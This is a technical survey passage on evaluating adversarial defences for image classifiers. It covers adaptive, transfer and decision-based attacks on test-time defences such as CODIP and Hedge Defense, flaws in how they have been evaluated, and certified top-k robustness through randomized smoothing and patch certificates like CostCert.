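When a defence is slow, an attacker can optimise against a faster version of it, called a surrogate, which might take fewer steps or consider fewer candidates. This is still a transfer attack, but the surrogate behaves mostly like the full defence. The tester then runs the full defence on the resulting images, so any wrong label it returns is a real failure.

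Decision-based attacks such as RayS need only the returned label, so they are a useful check when a gradient attack fails, but they require many queries. CODIP took 126 times as long as its base classifier on one CIFAR-10 network, so attacking it with 10,000 queries per image would take as long as 1.26 million predictions by the base classifier for each image.

### Nine defences re-tested

Croce and colleagues used these tools on nine defences that adapt to each input at prediction time. Some change the image and others change the model's internal state. The attacker knew how the defence worked and had its weights, but could not predict its random draws. All results are for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, except for closed-loop control, which used 2/255.

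| Defence | What it does at prediction time | Running time, as a multiple of the base classifier's | Original result | Re-test | Base classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary | raises confidence in the predicted label | 8 | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Hedge Defense | raises the summed loss of all labels | 46 | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Contrastive purification | adjusts the image using a contrastive loss | 407 | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
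| SODEF | passes features through a differential equation | 2 | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| AID-purifier | makes the image look clean to a second network | 40 | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| ADP | adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 176 | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| ATLD+ | takes one step towards images that a second network rates as clean | 4 | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Closed-loop control | corrects internal activations | 59 | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
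| SOAP | makes altered copies of the image agree | 518 | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

The original figure was too high for all nine defences, by anywhere from under 5 to more than 50 percentage points. Four of the defences (Hedge Defense, contrastive purification, SODEF and AID-purifier) did worse than their base classifiers.

In the first five rows of the table, the base classifier was adversarially trained and already robust, and none of the defences improved on it. The last four defences made a weak base classifier more robust, with ADP adding a substantial 33.7 points, but all four ended far below what adversarial training alone can achieve. A better attack could lower the re-tested figures further.

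AID-purifier shows how misleading a transfer test can be. The table compares attacks transferred from its base classifier with attacks on the complete defence:

| Dataset and budget | Defence, transfer attack | Defence, direct attack | Base classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.0% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 32.3% | 18.2% | 23.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers), 12/255 | 62.0% | 29.1% | 10.5% |

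On both CIFAR datasets, the transfer attack made the defence look helpful when it was harmful. On SVHN, the defence still beat its base classifier after a longer attack lowered the defence's accuracy to 25.0%, but Croce and colleagues obtained more than 40% with standard adversarial training alone.

Some of the original papers contained warning signs. In SOAP's evaluation, the single-step FGSM was often more effective than PGD, which should not happen if PGD is working properly. Attacks on ATLD+ worked better when they were generated on an unrelated network than on its own base classifier. This suggested the base classifier's gradients were masked, and a stronger attack reduced the base classifier's accuracy from 65.40% to 7.7%.

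No single attack was best for every defence. A transfer attack worked best against SODEF, a decision-based attack against the anti-adversary defence, and a gradient attack with some combination of BPDA and EoT against most of the others. The study therefore offers a set of methods to try, rather than a standard test like AutoAttack.

### Hedge Defense under an adaptive attack

Hedge Defense is the closest of the nine to a candidate-label defence, since it uses every label's loss to look for the correct one. Wu and colleagues had themselves tried an adaptive attack that was equivalent to BPDA except that it ignored the random starting point. The attack only slightly reduced the defence's benefit on one model.

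Croce and colleagues attacked a surrogate that took 5 defensive steps instead of 20. They used AutoAttack's version of PGD, aimed at five wrong labels in turn with 50 iterations each, and combined it with BPDA and four EoT draws. They then ran the full 20-step defence on the resulting images. The test covered 1,000 images and three adversarially trained networks:

| Network | Base classifier alone | Defence, attack computed on the base classifier | Defence, attack computed on the surrogate | Defence, worst of both attacks |
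|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| Second | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.6% | 59.2% |
| Third | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.8% | 45.2% |

Under the transfer attack, Hedge Defense seems to add 2.9, 6.3 and 9.1 points on the three networks. Under the worst of both attacks, the differences are −2.0, 0.0 and +0.2 points.

Images that fooled the surrogate usually fooled the full defence too, even though the surrogate ran only a quarter of the defence's steps. Adding the transfer attack from the base classifier lowered accuracy by at most another 0.6 points.

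The defence had no official code, so Croce and colleagues wrote their own version. With AutoAttack's standard output, it gave 69.2% on the first network, in line with the original paper's result for the same classifier. An error in their version is therefore unlikely to explain the poor results.

The evidence that Hedge Defense doesn't help is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. The 2.0-point difference on one of the three networks is a net change of 20 images out of 1,000. Kulkarni and Weng later re-tested the defence on three other CIFAR-10 networks, using the full test set and the worst of several attacks, and found differences of −0.33, +0.10 and −0.40 points. Across all six networks, the defence made predictions far slower and had little or no effect on robust accuracy.

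### When the saved images are not the hardest ones

#### AutoAttack's default output

AutoAttack is designed to measure the accuracy of the model it attacks, so it needs only one successful perturbation per image. If it finds none, it returns the original image by default, as it does for images the model misclassified from the start. This does not affect the attacked model's score, but it weakens a transfer test because many of the saved images are clean.

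An attack that fails to change the prediction may still move the image close to the decision boundary, and the defence's own perturbation may then push it over. Returning the clean image after a failed attack hides this weakness in the defence. AutoAttack also doesn't try to increase confidence in the wrong label once it has changed the prediction, so even its successful images may not transfer well.

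For SODEF, Croce and colleagues compared AutoAttack's output with images that maximised the loss whether or not they had fooled the base classifier:

| Budget | Base classifier under AutoAttack | SODEF on AutoAttack's output | SODEF on the highest-loss images |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| L2, 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

In both tests, an apparent gain of at least 7 points became a small loss. The attacker still used only the base classifier and needed no gradients through SODEF. The same change lowered the measured accuracy of Hedge Defense on the first network from 69.2% to 65.9%, before any adaptive attack.

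This matters for CODIP because Blau and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the base classifier and then tested the defence on the resulting images. One of their CIFAR-10 networks correctly classified 87.33% of clean images and 60.77% of attacked ones. If they used AutoAttack's default output, it altered only the 26.56% of images on which the attack succeeded, leaving nearly three-quarters of the "attacked" test set clean.

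The default output is a less likely explanation for CODIP's largest gains. On ImageNet with an L2 budget of 6.0, CODIP raised one network's accuracy from 10.35% to 34.0%. The attack failed on only 10.35% of images, so those images can account for less than a third of CODIP's correct answers. Some of the rest may have been clean images that the base classifier had misclassified, but many were probably real recoveries from AutoAttack.

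#### Label leaking

An attack can even make images easier to classify. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3 networks on attacked ImageNet images and tested each network on the kind of attack used in its training. One attack, FGSM, used the correct label to compute its single step. The other took a single step towards the label to which the network gave the lowest probability, without using the correct label.

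| Attack in training and testing | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step towards the least likely label | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

With FGSM, accuracy was 12 points higher on attacked images than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They argue that a single step computed from the correct label leaves a simple, predictable pattern in the image, and that a network trained on such images can learn to predict the label from the pattern. Top-5 accuracy also rose, from 93.2% on clean images to 96.9% at 8/255, so leaking can inflate candidate recall as well.

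The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, whose output is more varied. A one-step attack that doesn't use the correct label can still be weak. A network trained on examples made by one step towards the least likely label had 74.5% accuracy against the same kind of step at 8/255, but a similarly trained network had only 3.0% accuracy when the attack repeated the step.

Robust accuracy cannot be higher than clean accuracy, because the attacker is free to leave an image unchanged. If measured accuracy is higher under attack, the attack is not finding the worst case. This happened in the CODIP supplement, where Blau and colleagues tried different weights γ for the penalty on large changes. With γ = 10, accuracy was 34.01% on clean images but 41.65% on images attacked with an L2 budget of 1.0. The attack on the base classifier had apparently added information to the images that helped the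 defence.

Blau and colleagues did not use γ = 10 in their main tests. At their usual value of 300, accuracy was lower on attacked images than on clean ones. Still, the result at γ = 10 shows that the distance ranking can be more accurate on images that fool the base classifier than on clean images, so evaluators can't assume that such images are hard for CODIP.

### Is CODIP too expensive to attack?

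Blau and colleagues attack only the classifier, arguing that an attack on CODIP and similar methods is "computationally impossible". Developers of earlier defences made related arguments. Those behind closed-loop control considered adaptive attacks infeasible, partly because they thought the gradients of its internal optimisation were too hard to calculate. Croce and colleagues broke the defence by approximating those gradients.

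Attacking the whole defence takes a lot of computation but is feasible. On CIFAR-10, the full version of CODIP runs 30 steps for each of ten labels, or 300 gradient computations per prediction. An attack with 100 steps would need 30,000 gradient computations per image, plus the computation to differentiate through the searches. Croce and colleagues' attack on SOAP was of a similar scale. SOAP needs 110 forward and backward passes to purify an image, and the attack ran for 1,000 iterations, or about 110,000 passes per image. However, that network was fairly small, and using BPDA avoided the need to compute second derivatives.

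One feature of CODIP makes it harder to attack than SOAP or Hedge Defense. Those defences end by classifying a perturbed image, so an attacker can treat the perturbation as a constant and still get a gradient from the classifier. CODIP instead discards the perturbed images and returns the label i with the smallest ‖δᵢ‖₂. If the attacker treats every δᵢ as a constant, the distances don't depend on the input and the gradient is zero.

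An attacker therefore needs an approximation of how the distances change. One option is to differentiate through a shorter search for only two labels, the correct label y and its closest rival j, and to maximise

‖δ_y(x′)‖₂ − ‖δⱼ(x′)‖₂

A positive value means that the defence ranks the rival ahead of the correct label. With ten steps instead of 30, this surrogate needs 20 gradient computations, compared with 300 for the full defence. The search can't be too short, because all of CODIP's steps have the same length before clipping, so every candidate will have moved about equally far after a few steps.

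The CODIP supplement suggests that ten search steps retain much of the method's behaviour. Cutting the search from 30 steps to ten lowered accuracy from 84.86% to 70.28% on clean images and from 66.96% to 61.67% under the 8/255 attack. A ten-step surrogate would be imperfect, but so was the five-step copy of Hedge Defense. An attacker could also replace the search with the linear distance formula, which needs only the logits and their gradients.

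None of this shows that such an attack would succeed. The CODIP paper mentions a white-box attack in an appendix, but its main tables report only attacks on the classifier. Croce and colleagues' study of nine defences did not test CODIP or TETRA, which appeared later, but it does show that some slow, iterative defences can be attacked. Until someone attacks the distance ranking directly, CODIP's main results describe recovery from attacks on its base classifier.

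### Scoring each image by its worst attack

Kulkarni and Weng's defence classifies each image twice, using the first prediction to decide which internal units to switch off for the second. They tested it with nine attacks and counted an image as correct only if the defence returned the right label under all nine.

Three of the nine attacks targeted the complete defence: AutoAttack, RayS, and AutoAttack's version of PGD with 20 EoT draws. The other six targeted the base classifier, to exploit the defence's dependence on that classifier's first prediction. When these transfer attacks used PGD, they kept the image with the highest loss even if it had not fooled the base classifier, which avoids the problem with AutoAttack's default output.

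The worst-case score changed the conclusion for one version of the defence. These are the results for a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255:

| Version | AutoAttack | Worst of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Base classifier | 56.17% | 56.12% |
| Defence without random noise | 59.00% | 56.12% |
| Defence with random noise in the first prediction | 60.26% | 57.46% |

The version without noise seems to add 2.8 points when tested with AutoAttack alone, but its worst-case score shows no gain, as Kulkarni and Weng had expected. Adding noise made the first prediction harder to control, and 1.3 points of the gain remained.

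That gain could still shrink under a stronger attack. The defence divides the logits of the first prediction by 0.01 before applying softmax, which multiplies the gaps between them by 100. The resulting probabilities are almost always close to 0 or 1, so very little gradient passes through them. An attack might do better by replacing this step with a smoother one when computing gradients. Even so, the test is much more demanding than most in this field, because it includes attacks on the defence's known weakness and a good result under one attack can't hide a bad result under another.

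### A test procedure for candidate-label defences

A test needs to attack both the candidate set and the ranking.

The first test attacks candidate membership, using a top-k attack with k equal to the number of candidates the defence actually keeps. If the tester has access to gradients, the attack can maximise the same gap that GSBA-K tracks, measured in logits instead of confidences.

Blau and colleagues designed an attack of this kind, RPGD, for the top-k version of TETRA. It replaces PGD's usual loss with a smooth approximation of the correct label's rank. On an ImageNet network, ordinary PGD left the correct label in the top 20 for about 60% of images, and RPGD lowered this by 2.5 points. The difference reached 5 points for larger k, but ordinary PGD was more effective for very small k.

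They argued that a loss of 2.5 points is small compared with the defence's gains. But this compares a loss in candidate recall under RPGD with gains in final accuracy under AutoAttack. A direct test would run the defence on the RPGD images and report its final accuracy.

The second attack targets the ranking. It keeps the correct label in the set and tries to make a wrong candidate score better. Against a distance-based defence, it increases the correct label's distance or reduces a rival's. Against a confidence-based defence, it raises the confidence that a rival reaches after its own perturbation. The gradients can come from a surrogate that uses fewer steps and only the strongest rivals, with expectation over transformation (EoT) if the defence is random. The complete defence must then label the finished images.

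**3. Attacking both together.** Some failures involve both the set and the ranking. Suppose a defence keeps two candidates, the correct label at a distance of 0.3 and a wrong label at 0.5. A third label is only 0.25 away, but its logit is too low for it to be in the set. If the attacker raises that logit until the third label replaces the wrong one, the defence returns the third label because it is the closest candidate. The correct label stays in the set, and its distance does not have to change.

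A combined attack should therefore aim for any wrong final label and use the images from the first two attacks as starting points. The tester should also run transfer attacks from the base classifier, keeping the highest-loss images, and run a decision-based attack on at least a small sample. An image counts as correct only if the defence labels it correctly under every attack. If the membership attack breaks 300 of 1,000 images, the ranking attack breaks 450, and 200 are in both groups, the defence has failed on 550 images and its accuracy is at most 45%.

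**4. Comparison with the base classifier at an equal budget.** Both systems should be tested on the same images, with the same perturbation limit and a comparable number of attack steps and restarts. Using fewer steps on a slow defence to save time would make it look better only because the attack was weaker. If the full test takes too much compute, testing fewer images is safer than weakening the attack. The report should then give the number of images that only the defence got right and the number that only the base classifier got right, since a small difference in accuracy may come from a few images.

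## What can be proved about top-k predictions

Attack tests give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but certificates can give a lower bound. A certificate is a proof, for one image, that no perturbation within a stated budget changes some property of the output, such as the correct label's place in the top five. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that have such a proof, which gives

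certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any particular attack

The proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only within its perturbation budget. An image without a certificate may be vulnerable, or the proof method may be too weak to certify it.

The main certificates for top-k predictions apply to systems that classify many altered copies of an image and count each label as a vote. The proofs bound how many votes an attacker can change.

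### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and ranks the labels by how often each one comes first. Let ε be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. The vote share of label i is

pᵢ = P(f(x + ε) = i)

and the smoothed classifier's top-k list, g_k(x), holds the k labels with the largest shares. Each copy casts one vote, so the base classifier's softmax confidences play no part.

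An attacker who moves the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If that distance is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, and the votes can't change much. A label or group of labels with share p before the attack must end up between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖₂/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, a perturbation half as long as σ can move a share of 50% no lower than 31% and no higher than 69%. These limits hold for any base classifier.

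#### The top-k theorem

Jia and colleagues used these limits to find a radius R within which a label l stays in the top k. Let q be a lower bound on the vote share of l. Take the k other labels with the largest upper bounds on their shares, and let s_t be the sum of the t smallest of those k bounds. Then l is in g_k(x + δ) whenever ‖δ‖₂ < R, where R solves

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − R/σ) = min over t = 1, …, k of Φ(Φ⁻¹(s_t) + R/σ) / t

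The left side is the smallest share that l can have after the attack. The right side is an upper bound on the share of the weakest of its k rivals. The weakest rival matters because the attacker has to raise all k above l to push l off the top-k list. If t rivals together hold a given share, the weakest of them holds at most 1/t of it.

For k = 1, the solution is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(s₁)), the standard formula for a single prediction. Jia and colleagues also proved that the radius is tight, meaning that for any longer perturbation, there is a base classifier that fits the same bounds but for which l drops out of the list, provided the bounds allow shares that add up to 1.

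#### Why the radius grows with k

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the correct label has 40% of the votes, while its three strongest rivals have 45%, 10% and 3%. Treating these shares as exact, the theorem gives:

| k | Weakest rival the attacker must lift | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | none |
| 2 | 10% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.41 |

When a model already ranks a wrong label first, the correct label cannot be certified as its top-1 prediction. Each increase in k adds another, lower-scoring label that an attacker must raise above the correct one to push it out of the top k.

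A larger k increases the radius even when all the wrong labels have equal shares of the vote. If the correct label has 50% and five wrong labels have 10% each, the radius is 0.32 for k = 1 and 0.48 for k = 5. Any one of the five could overtake the correct label just beyond 0.32, but all five can't overtake it at that distance, because each vote goes to only one label.

#### Certified accuracy

Vote shares have to be estimated, so Jia and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and computed a confidence interval for every label's share. They made the intervals wide enough that all of them contain the true shares with a probability of at least 99.9%, then solved for R by binary search. The remaining risk of at most 0.1% comes from an unlucky draw of noise, and a cleverer attacker can't increase it.

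The base classifiers were public networks, a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. These are the certified accuracies for every L2 perturbation smaller than 0.5, with σ = 0.5:

| Dataset | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.2% | 58.8% | 67.2% | |
| ImageNet | 46.6% | | 57.8% | 62.8% |

The certified radius is small compared with the budgets used in attack tests. On a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, changing every value by 4/255 gives an L2 length of about 6.1, twelve times the certified radius. Blau and colleagues' L2 attacks on ImageNet used budgets of 3.0 and 6.0.

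More noise can extend the radius, but Jia and colleagues found that it lowers accuracy on clean images. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the top-1 radius for σ = 0.5 cannot exceed about 1.9.

A related certificate covers attacks limited by the number of pixels they change instead of by their L2 length. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports a certified top-3 accuracy of 69.2% on ImageNet against an attacker who can change any five pixels arbitrarily.

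Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that smoothing typically needs 10,000 to 100,000 forward passes per input to give tight bounds, and that certified accuracy drops sharply if the base classifier has not been trained on noisy images. Their method avoids most of those passes by approximating the network as locally linear, but it certifies only the top label.

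### Certificates against patches

A sticker on an object can change a small part of the image by any amount while leaving the rest unchanged. The L2 norm of such a change can be far larger than smoothing can certify. In *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) present CostCert, which instead relies on most of the image being unchanged. It guarantees that the correct label stays in the top k wherever the attacker places one square patch of a given size.

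CostCert makes 224 copies of a 224 × 224 image, each keeping only a band of 19 columns. The base classifier labels each copy, and the number of votes for a label serves as its confidence. A patch 32 pixels wide overlaps at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands, so the attacker controls at most Δ = 50 votes.

#### Counting the attacker's options

The certificate depends on whether Δ votes are enough to push the correct label out of the top k. Earlier methods, such as PatchGuard, compare the correct label with one wrong label at a time and assume that the wrong label gets all Δ votes. With 1,000 classes, this amounts to giving the attacker up to 999Δ votes. Checking every possible division of the votes would be exact, but 50 votes can be divided among 999 wrong labels in about 10⁸⁶ ways.

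CostCert computes only the cheapest way to succeed. For each possible position of the patch, it does the following:

1. It discards every copy that the patch touches. The remaining votes, vᵢ for label i, are out of the attacker's reach.
2. It counts the labels that have at least as many of these votes as the correct label y, including y itself. If there are n, the attacker needs another k − n + 1 labels to draw level with y.
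3. It selects the labels closest behind y and adds up the votes they lack:

C = Σ (v_y − vⱼ), summed over the k − n + 1 selected labels j

If C is greater than Δ at every position, y stays in the top k. If k or more wrong labels already tie with y or rank above it, there is no certificate.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with 17 copies of a panda photograph, which produce 9 votes for "panda", 4 for "dog" and 4 for "cat". A patch that covers three of the panda copies leaves 6, 4 and 4 votes. A pairwise comparison adds the three lost votes to "dog" and, separately, to "cat". Each then has 7 votes, so by this method "panda" could fall to third place. But "dog" and "cat" would each need two extra votes to tie with "panda", four in total, and the attacker has only three. "Panda" therefore stays in the top two, as long as the other patch positions also pass.

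*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) had already used a greedy vote count to certify top-k predictions against attackers who change a limited number of input features.

#### Results

Zhou and colleagues compared three certificates on ImageNet, all with the same vision transformer as the base classifier. The pairwise method uses the same votes as CostCert, so any difference between those two comes from how they count the attacker's options. PatchGuard also uses pairwise comparisons, but it masks some of the copies to limit the patch's influence. These are the certified accuracies for a patch 32 pixels wide, which covers 2% of the image:

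| k | Pairwise | PatchGuard | CostCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0% | 43.5% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 47.2% | 52.5% | 52.8% |
| 3 | 49.8% | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| 5 | 52.1% | 62.2% | 66.4% |

With k = 1, the attacker needs to push only one other label above the correct one, so pairwise counting does not exaggerate the attacker's power, and the two methods would tie without PatchGuard's masking. The masking puts PatchGuard ahead but lowers clean top-1 accuracy from 70.3% to 68.9%. With k = 5, CostCert leads PatchGuard by 3.1 points for a 1% patch and 5.7 points for a 3% patch.

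The difference is greatest for large patches. A patch 96 pixels wide can control 114 of the 224 votes, and PatchGuard's certified accuracy drops to zero. CostCert still certified 29.9% to 57.3% of images, depending on the dataset and on whether k was 5 or 10. For 2,365 ImageNet images, all 224 copies voted for the correct label, so the patch leaves that label with at least 110 votes. Pairwise counting allows the same 114 votes to go to each of the 999 rivals, so it can't rule out the correct label coming last. Raising two rivals to 110 votes each would take 220 votes, more than the patch controls, so CostCert certifies that the correct label stays in the top two.

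Unlike smoothing, CostCert gives a certificate with no sampling error, because it classifies every copy in a fixed set. CostCert took 1,048 seconds to analyse the ImageNet validation set. The experiments covered only single square patches, and the guarantee would not cover an attacker who used two patches or a larger one.

### A certified list does not identify the correct label

For those 2,365 images, a top-2 certificate guarantees that the correct label is one of the top two, but does not identify which one. An attacker who can give 114 votes to one wrong label might put any of the 999 wrong labels first, leaving the correct label second.

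Certified accuracy depends on the correct label, which is a further problem when the certificate is used on a new image. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, point out that Jia and colleagues compute the radius for the true label, which is unknown once the system is in use. A system can still compute a radius for each label on its list. If a label's radius around the attacked image exceeds the attacker's budget, that label must also be on the smoothed classifier's list for the clean image. The attack therefore did not add the label, though the label may still be wrong.

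Leino and Fredrikson propose certifying the whole set, since any member could be correct. Requiring the top k labels to stay the same is too strict, because the second and third labels may be close enough to swap even when the first is secure. Their alternative, relaxed top-K robustness, requires the set of top k labels to stay fixed for at least one k between 1 and K.

One method trains networks with a known limit on how fast the gaps between logits can change, so certifying a prediction takes little more computation than making it. On CIFAR-100, with an L2 budget of 0.141 and K = 5, the correct label was in a certified set for 36.0% of images, compared with 28.1% for a network trained to certify only the top label. An attacker within that budget cannot change the certified set, but the user still has to choose a label from it.

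### Why these proofs do not cover candidate-label defences

Both voting methods alter images in a way that is fixed in advance, so the attacker can change the image but not the noise distribution or the positions of the bands. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) states that smoothing requires the clean and attacked images to go through the same smoothed classifier with the same noise distribution.

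Even letting the amount of noise depend on the image can break the proof. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) showed in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* that earlier methods that did this lacked valid guarantees, and that a sound version can vary the noise only under strict restrictions.

Candidate-label defences depend far more heavily on the image. CODIP computes a separate perturbation δᵢ for each label from the gradients at the image it receives, so an attacker who changes the image also changes every δᵢ. The altered copies of the clean image need not overlap with those of the attacked image, so the argument behind smoothing does not apply. The patch argument fails too, because changing one pixel can affect the gradients everywhere, which lets the attacker influence every copy.

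These defences usually take their candidates from the base classifier's ranking, but a smoothing certificate applies to the list ranked by votes. If a defence used the vote-ranked list instead, with five candidates, Jia and colleagues' ImageNet result would guarantee a candidate recall of 62.8% within an L2 radius of 0.5. But final accuracy also depends on ranking accuracy, which would have no guaranteed minimum above zero.

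#### Smoothing the whole defence

Smoothing can use any function as its base classifier, so in principle it could certify a complete candidate-label defence. The system would make noisy copies of the image, run the entire defence on each, and take a vote among the returned labels. Denoised smoothing already works this way, using a denoiser to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that the certificate stays valid with this added step.

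The obstacle is computing time. CODIP with 20 candidates took 133 times as long as its base classifier on ImageNet, so running it on 100,000 noisy copies of one image would take as long as 13.3 million predictions by the base classifier. The certificate would also apply to the new smoothed system rather than to CODIP itself, and its radius could be zero if CODIP's answers varied too much under noise.

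Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, found a way to certify some defences that adapt to the image in several steps. In their system, one network looks at a noisy copy and decides which parts of the image matter, and a second step looks at a masked copy with fresh noise. Each look at the image uses up part of a shared noise budget:

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_m²

where σⱼ is the noise in step j and σ determines the certified radius. On ImageNet, this improved certified accuracy by up to 1.6 percentage points over ordinary smoothing.

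Applying the same formula to a single 30-step search shows how hard it would be to certify CODIP directly. If every step used a new noisy copy of the image, keeping σ at 0.5 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 2.7 in each step, on pixel values between 0 and 1. Reusing one noisy copy for all the steps would avoid this, but that amounts to smoothing the whole defence. Lyu and colleagues leave defences that optimise at prediction time to future work, and say an extension of their theory might cover one of them, the anti-adversary defence.
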